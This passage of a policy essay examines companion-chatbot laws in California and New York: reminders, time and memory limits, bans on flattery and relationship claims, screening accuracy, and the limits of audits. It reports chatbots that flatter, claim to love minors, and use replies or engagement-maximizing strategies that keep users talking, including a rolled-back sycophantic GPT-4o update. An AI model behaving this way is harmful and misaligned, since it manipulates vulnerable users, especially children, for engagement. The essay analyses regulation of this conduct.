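A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may help someone who is losing track of what she is talking to. It seems less likely to help the people Moore and colleagues studied, some of whom knew the chatbot wasn't human but believed it was uniquely conscious. A reminder could even backfire if the user says goodbye in response and the chatbot answers with one of the replies that make people stay.

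California is about to replace its reminder with stricter rules. The new law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, though parents can change the settings, Xinhua reports. The law also turns off memory between conversations by default, and most of its requirements start on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

A time limit restricts hours of use, while a memory limit restricts how much earlier conversation the model reads. If hours of use do the damage, by replacing sleep or friends, a time limit is the right remedy. If the accumulated conversation does the damage, starting a new one without the old text would help more, because a child who stops after an hour can reopen the same conversation the next day with every love letter still in it.

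Bans on particular chatbot replies assume that those replies cause harm. SB 1119 makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play and excessive flattery with children. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed in October, goes further by prohibiting chatbots from flattering minors, claiming a personal relationship with them, or suggesting that the chatbot is alive or feels human emotions. It applies to most general chatbots as well as companion apps, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

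| Measure | Users covered | Starts | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's three-hour reminder (SB 243) | Known minors | January 2026 | Long sessions do harm, and a reminder shortens them or changes their effect |
| New York's three-hour notice | Everyone | November 2025 | Forgetting that the chatbot isn't human leads to harm |
| California's time limits (SB 1119) | Children, by default | July 2027 | Hours of use do harm |
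| New York's ban on flattery and relationship claims | Minors | January 2027 | The replies themselves do harm, or are wrong whatever their effect |

The last row has two possible justifications because the case for a ban doesn't always depend on an effect on conversation length, or on anything else. Someone may think it wrong to tell a child that a machine loves her even if she closes the app a minute later.

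The direction of the effect still matters for enforcing a ban. New York's law applies "at any point" in an interaction, so long conversations will contain more violations even if the risk per reply is constant. If a long romantic exchange also raises the risk per reply afterward, a company that tests only opening messages will underestimate that risk.

Companies have adopted measures with similar assumptions. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic GPT-4o update to correct the model's behaviour, and in August it announced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions. The safety summaries that ChatGPT carries between conversations depend on identifying the users at risk.

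Screening of that kind is difficult because such users are rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. Suppose a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 300 correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so about three quarters of the flags would be false. That error rate is acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot more careful, but not if it triggers a call to the police. The Stanford team also proposed detection filters, and acknowledged that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

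The new laws mostly identify vulnerable people by age, which is simpler, but an adult in a crisis then gets little beyond notices and crisis referrals. The different remedies can also conflict. New York's law bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about her health in any previous session. Read literally, that would prohibit a safety summary recording that she had mentioned suicide the day before. (The law leaves the state's rules on crisis referral in place and lets the attorney general issue regulations, so New York may well allow such notes.)

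### Acting before the direction is known

Lawmakers can act before they are certain. If the harm is a child's death and the remedy is a notice on a screen, a modest chance that the notice helps is enough to justify it. Waiting for a good trial also carries a risk, because people go on using the chatbots in the meantime.

The argument gets weaker as the remedy gets more expensive. Suppose that, for every 100,000 users, a ban on affectionate replies would prevent 20 serious harms if affection is a cause. If it isn't, the ban would leave 5 people seriously worse off, because they lose a comfort and gain nothing. With p as the probability that affection is a cause, the ban does more good than harm if

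20p > 5(1 − p), which means p > 0.2

A one-in-five chance is then enough. But if the ban would leave 40 people worse off, p has to be above two thirds, and the existing evidence on affection doesn't clearly support a probability that high.

Restrictions on companion chatbots could harm some of the people who use them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee accepts in its analysis that these chatbots can, at their best, improve social skills, support learning or ease loneliness. Do and colleagues' study of Reddit suggests that some people suffer when a company changes or withdraws their companion. New York's law also prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions, which might stop a chatbot from asking a withdrawn teenager whether she is all right.

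Vague wording is another problem. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might make its chatbot cold to every child. OpenAI nevertheless supported California's bill and praised it for preserving access to useful tools, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

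A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can also waste effort without hurting anyone directly. If long prefixes cause the behaviour, a company that adds a pop-up and does nothing else has left the fault in its model. Fixing how a chatbot behaves after 200 turns seems a safer choice, because better replies would help whether or not the bad ones were prolonging the conversations.

Companies could measure the effect of more frequent reminders while complying with the three-hour rules. The rules set only a maximum interval, so an operator could randomly assign some users to get a reminder every hour and others every three hours, then compare how long they talk and how they are doing a month later. This would take far less work than estimating the effect from ordinary logs.

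### What outsiders can't check

Only Anthropic can repeat its count, because other researchers don't have access to the 1.5 million Claude conversations. They can apply the same definitions to other logs, since Sharma and colleagues published their labelling instructions. Anthropic itself keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the team had to study trends in conversations that users had chosen to rate.

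Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence that would separate cause from consequence: the hidden instructions and saved notes behind each reply, the results of the company's own randomised tests, and the signals it used in training. This limits what a law can require. An early version of SB 243, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. The enacted text dropped this requirement and kept the reminder, which anyone with an account can check by using the chatbot for three hours. New York's law does cover replies that put engagement ahead of safety, but the attorney general would probably need internal documents to prove that a reply did this.

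The new reporting rules will help only a little. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols. The report may contain nothing else, not even the number of users or conversations, so a doubling of referrals could mean more people in danger, better detection or a more popular app. SB 1119 adds independent audits, but according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

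Some of this secrecy protects users, who have told these chatbots things they have told nobody else. Another California Assembly analysis, of a bill on children's use of chatbots, describes an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes a conversation within 48 hours. A teenager might reasonably want that, but if she came to harm the following week, nobody could find out what the chatbot had written to her.
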